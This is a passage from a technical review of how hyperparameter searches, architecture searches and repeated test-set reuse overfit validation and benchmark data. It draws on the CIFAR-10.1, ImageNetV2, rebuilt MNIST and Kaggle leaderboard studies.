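Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches from one of the seven studies. Each search tried 500 configurations on one of ten binary classification datasets, and the study varied the amount of data, the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the way of splitting the data. They fitted a statistical model that estimates how each of these factors changes the odds of overtuning when the others are held fixed. The table shows the model's coefficients as multipliers of those odds.

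| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five random splits instead of one | 0.77 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of one split | 0.62 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 |
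| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

Elastic net is a linear model with penalties on its weights, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees. The choice of algorithm affected overtuning more than any other factor in the table, and the simplest algorithm was the least prone to it. With more data, overtuning was less frequent and, when it happened, smaller.

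The effect of the metric is less consistent. Log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions, and ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Overtuning occurred more often with these two metrics than with accuracy, but was smaller in relative size. In the other studies' records, accuracy was generally more prone to overtuning than log loss.

In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning rise with the length of the search until about three quarters of the way through the 500 trials and then level off, roughly as one would expect from the winner's curse.

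Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimization programs, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials. The Bayesian searches were slightly more likely to overtune (the odds were 1.09 and 1.21 times as high), but the amount of overtuning was substantially smaller. The researchers suggest that a Bayesian search's statistical model may smooth out some of the noise in the validation scores. HEBO's final choice was also closer than random search's to the best candidate each had tried. For SMAC3, the difference from random search was too small to distinguish from chance.

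### Random search and Bayesian search

Bayesian optimization reuses the validation set adaptively. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) tried to separate the effect of this adaptivity from the ordinary winner's curse. They used random search and SMAC3 to choose both a learning algorithm and its settings on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets. They ran each search for 250 trials and repeated it 100 times per dataset. On the larger datasets, they trained on 1,000 examples, validated on 500 and tested on the rest.

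They average the validation–test gap of the candidate proposed at each step over the 100 repetitions, whether or not that candidate became the best so far. In random search, a candidate's step number is unrelated to how well it happens to suit the validation data, so the average gap should be near zero throughout. If the gap grows with the step number in Bayesian search, the search must be steering towards configurations that suit its particular validation examples.

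The gap between validation and test scores grew over the course of the search. On the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 examples, the early proposals had almost no gap. The last ones scored about 0.8 points higher on the validation set than on the test set, or 0.5 points higher with ten-fold cross-validation. This growth was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of the 19 with more classes, and only 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

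The gap for the model a search finally selects also includes the winner's curse. On Adult, the gap was 2.2 points after 250 Bayesian trials with a single validation split. If the 250 candidates had been equally good and their errors independent, the gap with 500 validation examples would have been more than 4 points. Across all the two-class datasets, the average gap was 3.3 points and the median was 2.3.

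Larger validation sets shrink the gap for both random and Bayesian search, but more slowly for Bayesian search. On the Adult dataset, Schröder and colleagues found that the gap was 1.1 times as large with Bayesian search as with random search when the validation set had 100 examples, and 3.3 times as large when it had 5,000. Part of this increase comes from random search's gap becoming very small, but adaptivity still had an effect at 5,000 examples.

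Bayesian search found models that did better on the test data, despite its larger gap. The gap would matter if the test set guided the search. Fregonara and colleagues measured gains for random search only. The results on Adult suggest that a Bayesian search on CIFAR-10's test images would inflate its score more than their random search did.

### The best network on paper and the network a search would choose

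A table of results for every network in a search space, such as NAS-Bench-201, also lets researchers see what a perfect search would return. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, used NASBench-101, which has CIFAR-10 results for 423,624 networks, each trained three times. They simulated a search that trains every network once and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy.

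That network scored 95.15% on the validation set and 94.08% on the test set. The highest test accuracy in the benchmark is 94.32%, so even a complete search ended 0.24 points below it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times, picking one of the three validation results at random for each network, the chosen network's test accuracy averaged 94.18%, 0.14 points below the maximum. Some of that shortfall isn't a real loss, because the 94.32% is the best of 423,624 test scores and so is probably a little too high.

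Searches with a limited budget fall further short than the complete search, mostly because they never try the best networks. After training 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66% on the test set and evolutionary search 93.97%, which is 0.52 and 0.21 points below the complete search. By comparison, validation noise lowered the complete search's test accuracy by 0.14 points. More searching does not always help, however. Wen and colleagues train a model to predict which networks will do well and then validate the most promising ones. They note that validating more of them can lower the test accuracy of the final choice. This form of overtuning occurs because some networks rank higher on validation than on test data.

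On CIFAR-100, a stronger search method can lose its lead on new data. In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues compared evolutionary algorithms with random search and with a simple local search, which changes one part of a network at a time and keeps the best version. They judged each method by the trade-offs between accuracy and computation that it found in a benchmark of about 208,000 networks.

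One of the two evolutionary algorithms had the highest validation accuracy, followed by local search. When the researchers measured the same networks on test images, both evolutionary algorithms fell behind local search between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, but after 100,000 there was no significant difference between them. Random search was clearly worst on both sets. Den Ottelander and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more powerful methods overfitting to the validation set. In a much larger search space of about 104 billion networks, the evolutionary algorithms' lead also shrank on test data, and the most accurate networks found by one of them were less accurate when tested again. That experiment had only six runs per method. To save computing time, the researchers had all networks in the benchmark take their weights from one large shared network, so the scores approximate what separate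 training would give.

### Fifty million hyperparameters and fifty images

Most searches tune a handful of settings, which limits how closely they can fit a validation set. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, removed that limit by tuning millions of hyperparameters at once. Their method estimates how a small change in each hyperparameter would alter the validation loss once the network's weights have adjusted to the change. It then moves all the hyperparameters in the direction that lowers the loss, much as ordinary training updates weights, rather than scoring candidates one by one.

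One experiment tested how far the method could overfit. It used 50 training images and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10 and gave every weight in the network its own weight decay, which for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, came to more than 50 million hyperparameters. The network reached 100% accuracy on both sets but much lower accuracy on the test images. Tuning so many hyperparameters on the validation images had in effect made them a second training set.

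The number of hyperparameters does not by itself determine how much overfitting the validation set hurts test performance. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Lorraine and colleagues tuned 6,659 hyperparameters, which controlled a small network that learned to distort the training images. Tuning raised the main network's accuracy from 92.5% to 95.1% on validation images and from 92.6% to 94.6% on test images, leaving a gap of half a point between the two. On a language-modelling task, tuning about 1.7 million hyperparameters gave slightly better test results than tuning seven.

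They also trained a simple classifier on MNIST with different shares of the data held out for validation. With a single weight decay for the whole model, the usual 10% worked well. With a separate weight decay for each weight, the best share was much larger, and retraining the model on all the data afterwards became critical.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Cross-validation has the most consistent support. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, it made overtuning rarer and smaller, and it narrowed the performance gap between the selected model and the best candidate in the search. Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times helped most, but it takes 25 training runs per candidate. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation takes five and narrowed the gap about four fifths as much. The advantage is greatest for small datasets.

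Cross-validation doesn't make the selected model's score a fair estimate. Schröder and colleagues ran Bayesian search with ten-fold cross-validation on four datasets. The final models still had an average gap of 1.8 points, and later proposals drifted towards the validation data. They advise against using the same fixed folds both to guide a search and to report its result.

With a fixed split, a hyperparameter search scores every candidate on the same validation examples, so a long search can settle on settings that happen to suit those examples. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider et al., 2024) proposes drawing a new split for every candidate. A group of similar settings then keeps scoring well only if it does well on many different splits. The drawback is that a candidate can score better than others because its split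 was easier. Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling greatly improved the final model when each candidate had a single training–validation split, often enough to compete with standard cross-validation while using less computation.

Schneider and colleagues found a narrower benefit when they examined overtuning in the same data. Across all settings, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely (odds 1.04 times as high). In searches that used a single split and ROC AUC, however, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about a quarter and led to better final models. It also widened the validation–test gap in these searches by about 0.055 on the metric's 0-to-1 scale. A reshuffled search can therefore choose a better model while giving a worse estimate of its performance, which makes a separate test set even more important.

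Stopping a search early has a smaller effect. *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization* (Makarova, Shen et al., 2021) proposes a stopping rule for searches that use cross-validation. As Schneider and colleagues describe it, the search ends when the largest improvement that still seems plausible is smaller than the uncertainty in the best candidate's score so far. When they applied such a rule to HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, overtuning fell only slightly, because cross-validation and HEBO had each already reduced it. The rule's clearer benefit is that it saves computing time, though stopping too soon can prevent the search from finding a better model.

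The two groups got conflicting results about which models are at risk. In the 2021 experiments on 19 datasets, the test performance of elastic nets often got worse as the search continued, but in Schneider and colleagues' data, elastic net was the algorithm least prone to overtuning. The datasets differ, and the training methods may too, so neither result is a safe reason to skip precautions with simple models.

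Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets and tried holding back a separate selection set to choose among the finalists. The final models got worse because the selection set took examples away from the search. Reshuffling worked better, and Lévesque found a further improvement from choosing the candidate that the Bayesian search's statistical model predicted would perform best, instead of the one with the highest single score. This requires no extra data, since the statistical model already pools information from similar candidates.

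Ng (1997) suggested another cautious approach, choosing a candidate ranked somewhat below the one with the best validation score. How far below depends on an estimate of how many candidates the validation set can compare before overfitting begins. Schneider and colleagues reported that this beat the usual rule on noisy synthetic data but could be too conservative when there was less noise.

A selection set could still help on CIFAR-10 despite Lévesque's result, because holding out 5,000 of 45,000 images harms a search much less than holding out a tenth of a small dataset. But with thousands of validation images, there is also less noise for a selection set to correct.

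## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and other old benchmarks

Researchers build new designs on earlier ones that scored well, so a decade of published models may have come to fit CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Tuning experiments don't measure this, because they only show how much a single search gains from the test set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested it directly by scoring existing models on about 2,000 new images of the same kind. A year later, Recht and colleagues added more models and a new test set for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, every model scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new images. But the models kept almost the same order and the best ones lost the least, which is the opposite of what heavy overfitting to the test set would produce.

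### Collecting CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Each noun has 1,000 to 2,500 images, many of them irrelevant. CIFAR-10 left good images unused for every noun, so Recht and colleagues could draw more from the same source.

1. They matched every CIFAR-10 image to its copy in the larger collection to find its keyword, and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. These 250 keywords cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The mixture within a class can be peculiar. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber".
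2. One researcher played the part of the students who labelled the original pictures. This researcher followed the original instruction sheet, looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword, and chose about 9,000 similar candidates.
3. Another researcher reviewed the candidates and removed any that were unclear or broke the labelling rules.
4. They drew a random sample with the same proportions of keywords as CIFAR-10, and replaced any image that nearly duplicated another new image or one already in CIFAR-10.

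The resulting test set is called CIFAR-10.1. Nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete, so no model could influence which images went into it. With 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model with 90% accuracy is about plus or minus one percentage point. A larger set would have narrowed the interval, but some keywords had few good images left, and the researchers did not want to add doubtful ones.

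### The three parts of an accuracy drop

The difference between a model's old and new scores is the sum of three terms.

| Term | Definition | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity gap | Old test score minus accuracy on unlimited images from the old source | Choices that depended on the old test images |
| Distribution gap | Accuracy on unlimited images from the old source minus the same for the new source | Differences in how people chose the images |
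| Sampling error | Accuracy on unlimited images from the new source minus new test score | Luck in drawing the new images |

One VGG network, a standard hand-designed model, scored 93.0% on the old test set and 84.9% on the new one. The confidence interval for the new score runs from 83.2% to 86.4%, so sampling error can't explain the 8.1-point drop. One model's results aren't enough to tell how much of the drop comes from each of the other two terms, so Recht and colleagues looked for a pattern across 34 models, from methods that predate deep learning to the most accurate networks of 2018.

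### How the models did

| Model | Old test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1, 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 6, 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 16, 14 |
| Network from architecture search | 95.4 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 19, 18 |
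| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 23, 24 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 27, 27 |
| AlexNet-style network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 30, 30 |
| Random features, largest version | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 31, 31 |
| Random features, smallest version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 1.9 | 34, 34 |

The random-features models use a single layer of filters copied from image patches, so they are much simpler than the networks above them. Across all 34 models, no model moved more than four places in the ranking. A straight line fits the scores well:

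new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76. The 2018 study covered 30 models, not including the AutoAugment networks, and its slope was 1.62.

The models that came out of automated searches did at least as well on the new test set as predicted by the line relating old scores to new ones. The network from architecture search, a CIFAR-10 version of NASNet, scored 88.8%, compared with a predicted 88.5%. The five models trained with AutoAugment, which searches for combinations of distortions to apply to the training images, had the five highest scores on the old test set and ranked first to fourth and sixth on the new one. The best of them scored 1.9 points above the predicted 93.6%. A Wide ResNet with AutoAugment beat a plain Wide ResNet by 2.5 points on the old images and by 4.5 points on the new ones, though the two may also have differed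 in other training details.

A small difference on the old test set can be misleading. Adding Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test images but by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

### The argument from the slope

The best model's lead over the 110-layer ResNet grew from 4.9 points on the old test set to 10.3 on the new one. Overfitting should have shrunk that lead, because later models went through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. With mild overfitting, each point gained on the old test set would bring less than a point on the new one (a slope below 1). In the extreme case, the newest models would do no better than older ones on new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptivity is an unlikely explanation for the drops and that most of the loss comes from the distribution gap.

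The slope is weaker evidence that newer models handle unfamiliar images better, because images that were harder for every model would also produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty along a cumulative bell curve. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2.

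On the probit scale, the nine models in the table dropped by between 0.42 and 0.50, with no clear trend from weakest to strongest. If every model lost exactly 0.46, an old score of 98.4% would become 95.4%, 93.0% would become 84.5%, and 83.3% would become 69.4%. The slope between the first and last of these is 1.7, almost the same as in the real data. The error rates in the table also grew by a larger factor for the better models. The main argument still holds, because extra overfitting in the newest models would have pushed them below this pattern, and they are not below it.

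However, the test could miss a small amount of overfitting. Suppose half a point of the best model's 98.4% came from fitting the test set. With a probit drop of 0.46, its expected score on the new images would be about 1.2 points lower, slightly more than the margin of error for 2,000 images. Fregonara and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.12 points when they tuned on CIFAR-10 test data. Overfitting of that size would lower the new score by only about 0.3 points, too little to see in one model's result. They could use CIFAR-10.1 to check their own gain because they averaged over many runs.

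### Other explanations for the drop

Recht and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.

Some of the old test images are too easy because they nearly duplicate training images. The researchers found about 800 of them, 8% of the test set, by looking at the closest matches for each test image. They counted a pair as near-duplicates if both pictures showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom or colours differed. Most models get 99% to 100% of these images right. A model that scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates scores (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 92.4% on the other images. The near-duplicates therefore add about 0.6 points to a VGG or ResNet score, and at most a point for any model. They add less than 0.2 points for a model that scores 98.4%, so removing them would slightly widen the lead of the best models.

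The hyperparameters could also have been chosen to suit the old images, in which case other settings should do much better on the new ones. The researchers tried seven learning rates, five dropout strengths (dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and five weight decays for a VGG network. The best setting raised accuracy on the new test set from 85.25% to 85.84%. This gain of 0.6 points is probably an overestimate, because they chose the setting by its score on the same 2,000 images, where the standard error is about 0.8 points.

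The new images might differ from the old ones in a way a network could learn. To test this, the researchers added half of the new images to the training set and scored a VGG network on the other half. It reached 85.06% and 85.36% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The small gain is weak evidence against such a difference, because about 1,000 images are only 2% of the enlarged training set and may be too few to change what the network learns. In the 2019 study, Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, and its confidence interval included 50%. The networks had only 3,200 images to learn from, so they could have missed a subtle difference.

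The new images don't seem to be harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one, without knowing which set each came from. They scored 0.8 points higher on the new images on average. Class balance also made little difference. CIFAR-10.1 has slightly too few ships, but on a version with equally sized classes the weaker models scored only about 0.3 points higher and the best model's drop was unchanged.

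### Overfitting that affects every model equally

Recht and colleagues grant that their argument can't rule out overfitting that raised every model's old score by about the same amount. If tuning on the test set had added three points to every old score, the line relating new scores to old ones would move down by about five points (1.69 × 3) and its slope would stay the same. They write that detecting this would probably take a test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one. They recommend that the creators of future benchmarks keep an extra test set hidden for several years.

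Their own cross-validation experiment partly serves as such a test, although they used it mainly to look for causes of the drop. CIFAR-10's official test images were randomly selected from each class, so the training images come from the same source. The researchers divided the 50,000 training images into five folds of 10,000 and used each fold in turn as the test set. They trained on the other four folds plus the official test images, which kept the training set at 50,000 images.

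| Model | Official test set | Average of the five folds | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.6 | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.2 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.3 | 93.0 |

All three models did slightly better on the folds than on the official test images, whereas they should have done worse if years of tuning had fitted them to those test images. A shared penalty of several points is therefore unlikely for these models, though a penalty of a tenth or two would be too small to distinguish from noise. The folds are not completely untouched data, since researchers also choose settings that let a network fit the training images quickly and accurately. Recht and colleagues raise this caveat about a similar experiment on ImageNet, where a ResNet's accuracy on training folds was also as high as on the official validation images.

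Most of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 is thus a distribution gap, but its cause is still unclear. The CIFAR-10.1 images may be harder examples of the same things, or they may show different things. *CIFAR 10.2* (Lu, Nott and colleagues) introduced another replication, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The training images make it easier to separate the two possibilities. If the new images are only harder, a network trained on them should still score lower on the new test images than on the old ones. If they show different things, the network should do better on the new test images than one trained on the same number of old images.

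### ImageNetV2 and the effect of choosing the pictures

Recht and colleagues replicated ImageNet's validation set because most papers tune and report results on it. They downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from Flickr, which supplied nearly all of the original validation images. Most of the candidates came from the year after the original collection ended. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency, which measures how clearly it belongs to its class.

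The researchers also included some original validation images to measure their selection frequencies. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions across the bands. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2. They also built two easier sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of images mattered.

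| New test set | How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images had an average of 0.71. The researchers checked the images in all three new sets and removed those with wrong labels, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest. That gap is about as wide as the range of accuracies among the convolutional networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

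On ImageNetV2, the slope was 1.11, with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19. Designs from architecture search, two versions each of NASNet and its successor PNASNet, held the top four places on both sets of images. They scored 82.5% to 82.9% on the old images and 72.1% to 72.2% on the new ones. Their drops of 10.3 to 10.7 points were a little smaller than the 11.3 points of the 152-layer ResNet. The small versions of these networks, designed for phones, did less well. One PNASNet fell from 74.1% to 60.9% and one NASNet from 74.0% to 60.8%, while a hand-designed VGG fell from 74.2% to 61.9%. A one-point difference between single models is within the noise, so this is not good evidence that the small networks had overfitted.

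### A bias in matching noisy measurements

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching the new images to the old ones by selection frequency had made the new images harder. Each image's frequency was estimated from only about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy, and images with the same measured frequency can differ in their true frequency.

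They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that match pile A by landing heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. The kept coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

Flickr candidates are like pile B, since most are less clear than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a similar filter. If a Flickr picture has a measured frequency of 0.75, chance probably raised the measurement above the true frequency. An ImageNet picture with the same measurement is more likely to have a higher true frequency. The same effect inflates the score of a search's winner.

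Engstrom and colleagues calculated the result exactly for a simplified version of the process. They assumed that the true frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), with parameters α and β for the Flickr pool and α + 1 and β for the original images. With n workers per picture, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new images is then distributed like the originals, and the rest like the unfiltered Flickr pool. If α = β = 2, ten workers give shares of 71% and 29%. Forty workers reduce the Flickr share to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

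To measure the bias, they showed the ImageNetV2 images and some of the original ones to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had been two points ahead in the first measurement. The new workers generally selected images more often, perhaps because of better pay and screening, so the researchers also looked for the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with only five workers per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause.

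They then estimated what the models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the originals.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new measurements from 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for the remaining noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

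The last estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points either way. It includes any adaptivity gap and the effect of any other differences between the two sets of images, which Engstrom and colleagues could not separate. They suspect that better modelling would explain more of the remainder, because some workers pick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging by different people, several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

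The correction also lowers the slope, which Engstrom and colleagues estimated at 1.13 before it and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. On average, a gain on the old ImageNet images therefore comes with about the same gain on the new ones, rather than a larger one. The interval extends down to 0.92, so later models could be losing up to 8% of each gain to overfitting. CIFAR-10.1 does not have this bias, because Recht and colleagues matched its images by keyword, which involves no noisy measurement. Its labellers could still have accepted slightly harder pictures than the students who labelled CIFAR-10 did.

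### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, allows an unusually clean test because its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt them from NIST's archive of handwritten characters, the source of the originals. They adjusted their image processing until the rebuilt training digits matched the released ones almost exactly. To check the match, they trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on MNIST. Its error was 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on the rebuilt copies of the same digits.

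The lost digits come from the same selection process as the official ones, and nobody had tuned on them in 25 years.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 digits | Error on the lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 0.41% | 0.51% |
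| VGG, 11 layers | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested, a combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did slightly worse on the lost digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 points. Yadav and Bottou read this as a real but mild effect of reusing the test set. Part of the gap may instead arise because the official digits are a little easier. Half of them came from only 48 people, all Census Bureau employees with neat handwriting. Error also rose by 0.24 points for nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by its most similar training digits. That method has essentially one setting to tune, which leaves little room to overfit the test set.

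The ranking of the models was almost the same on both sets, and the best settings for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine were the same on the official digits and the lost ones. The best size for the one-layer network changed from 700 hidden units to 1,100, but a statistical test found no difference in performance between sizes from 300 to 1,100.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same digits. Suppose one model misclassifies 200 of the 10,000 test digits and another misclassifies 170. Their error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, have overlapping confidence intervals. But if only the weaker model misclassifies 40 of the digits and only the stronger one misclassifies 10, the comparison depends on those 50 digits alone. The difference of 30 is more than four times its standard error, which is √50, or about 7. This conclusion would remain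 valid at 95% confidence even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. If the models were judged by their separate error rates, 50 experiments would be enough to widen the weaker model's interval to 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the stronger model's 1.7%. These figures assume that researchers list all the comparisons before running any, so they don't cover a researcher who chooses each model after seeing the previous scores.

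## Records of competitions and public leaderboards

A new test set is laborious to collect and differs in distribution from the original. Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids both problems by reserving part of every test set from the start. Roelofs and colleagues examined the records of 120 Kaggle competitions for test-set overfitting and found very little. Public rankings without such a reserve are easier to inflate.

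### Kaggle's public and private scores

The host of a competition releases training examples with labels and test examples without them. Kaggle randomly divides the test examples into a public part and a private part and doesn't reveal which example is in which. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score, which sets the ranking while the competition runs. After the deadline, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the winners.

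Participants can adapt their models to the public examples, as with any reused test set, but they get no feedback from the private ones. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap between the two parts, and the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptivity gap, apart from sampling error. Participants do have the private examples without labels, and could in principle fit a model to them by methods that need no labels. Roelofs and colleagues assumed that this was rare or had little effect, and the estimate depends on that assumption.

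### What 120 competitions showed

Roelofs and colleagues chose 120 classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and a metric used in at least ten competitions. Accuracy was the metric in 34 of them. The four with the most submissions have test sets of very different sizes.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
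| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

The researchers plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. The two rose together, whereas if participants had overfitted heavily, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, the line of best fit was close to the diagonal, where both scores are equal.

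They then looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public examples. In the voting and product-image competitions, public and private scores were still about equal. In the Allstate competition, public scores were about one point higher than private scores, at an accuracy of around 55%. In the speech competition, private scores were higher by a similar amount, which overfitting can't explain.

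Finally, they tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, they counted its mistakes on the whole test set and calculated a p-value, the probability that a random split into parts of the same sizes would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If there were no overfitting and every submission had its own random split, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the four largest competitions had more small p-values than that. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values and each team's first submission had the largest. Adaptive reuse would produce this order, since a team's first submission cannot depend on its earlier scores. But choosing the top 10% by public score also favours submissions that were lucky on the public examples, which lowers their p-values even if nobody adapted.

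When the test set is large, even a small effect can have a tiny p-value. With the Allstate competition's nearly 200,000 examples and an accuracy of 55%, the gap between the public and private scores has a standard error of 0.24 points. A gap of only one point is therefore about four standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in 25,000 splits. All the submissions to a competition also share a single split. If the public part happens to be slightly easier, thousands of similar models will get the same small p-value, although the calculation treats each one as separate evidence.

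For each competition, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the gap over all submissions. Most averages were between −2 and +2 points and spread evenly around zero, whereas general overfitting would have pushed them above zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, and each had a flaw in its test data.

| Competition | Flaw |
|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | The split between public and private examples was not random |
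| No. 3641 | About 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people |
| No. 12681 | Only 90 public examples |
| No. 12349 | Only 209 private examples |
| No. 5903 | Only 100 private examples |

Recordings from one person resemble each other, so 4,000 recordings from seven people carry much less information than 4,000 independent examples. With 90 examples, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap of several points is unremarkable. In all five competitions, the gap was smaller among the best submissions, although overfitting should have made it larger. The large gaps came almost entirely from competitions for university classes, which may get less quality control than those with prize money. Based on how the gaps varied with test set size, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive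 overfitting.

Results looked similar in the other 86 competitions, which used metrics such as ROC AUC. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't calculate error margins for these metrics without the individual predictions, and Kaggle publishes only the overall scores.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the usual view that adaptive overfitting is a major danger, and that non-random data splits may be a more pressing problem. The evidence is strong for large, popular competitions, but Kaggle participants know that hidden scores will decide the result, so they have a reason to distrust a lucky public score. Researchers who report accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set don't. The study also doesn't show that a public leaderboard can withstand a deliberate attack, such as the one that led Blum and Hardt to design the Ladder.

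A "shake-up", a large change in the rankings when the private scores appear, is a poor measure of overfitting, though participants often notice overfitting this way. When many teams have nearly equal scores, chance differences of a few hundredths of a point can move a team many places. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores instead of ranks.

### Regression and small drug datasets

Roelofs and colleagues left open whether there is more overfitting in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Tetko, van Deursen and Godin, in *Be aware of overfitting by hyperparameter optimization!*, warn that searching a large space of settings can overfit models that predict how well chemicals dissolve, a regression task. But the Bayesian searches that Schröder and colleagues ran rarely overfit their validation data on regression tasks.

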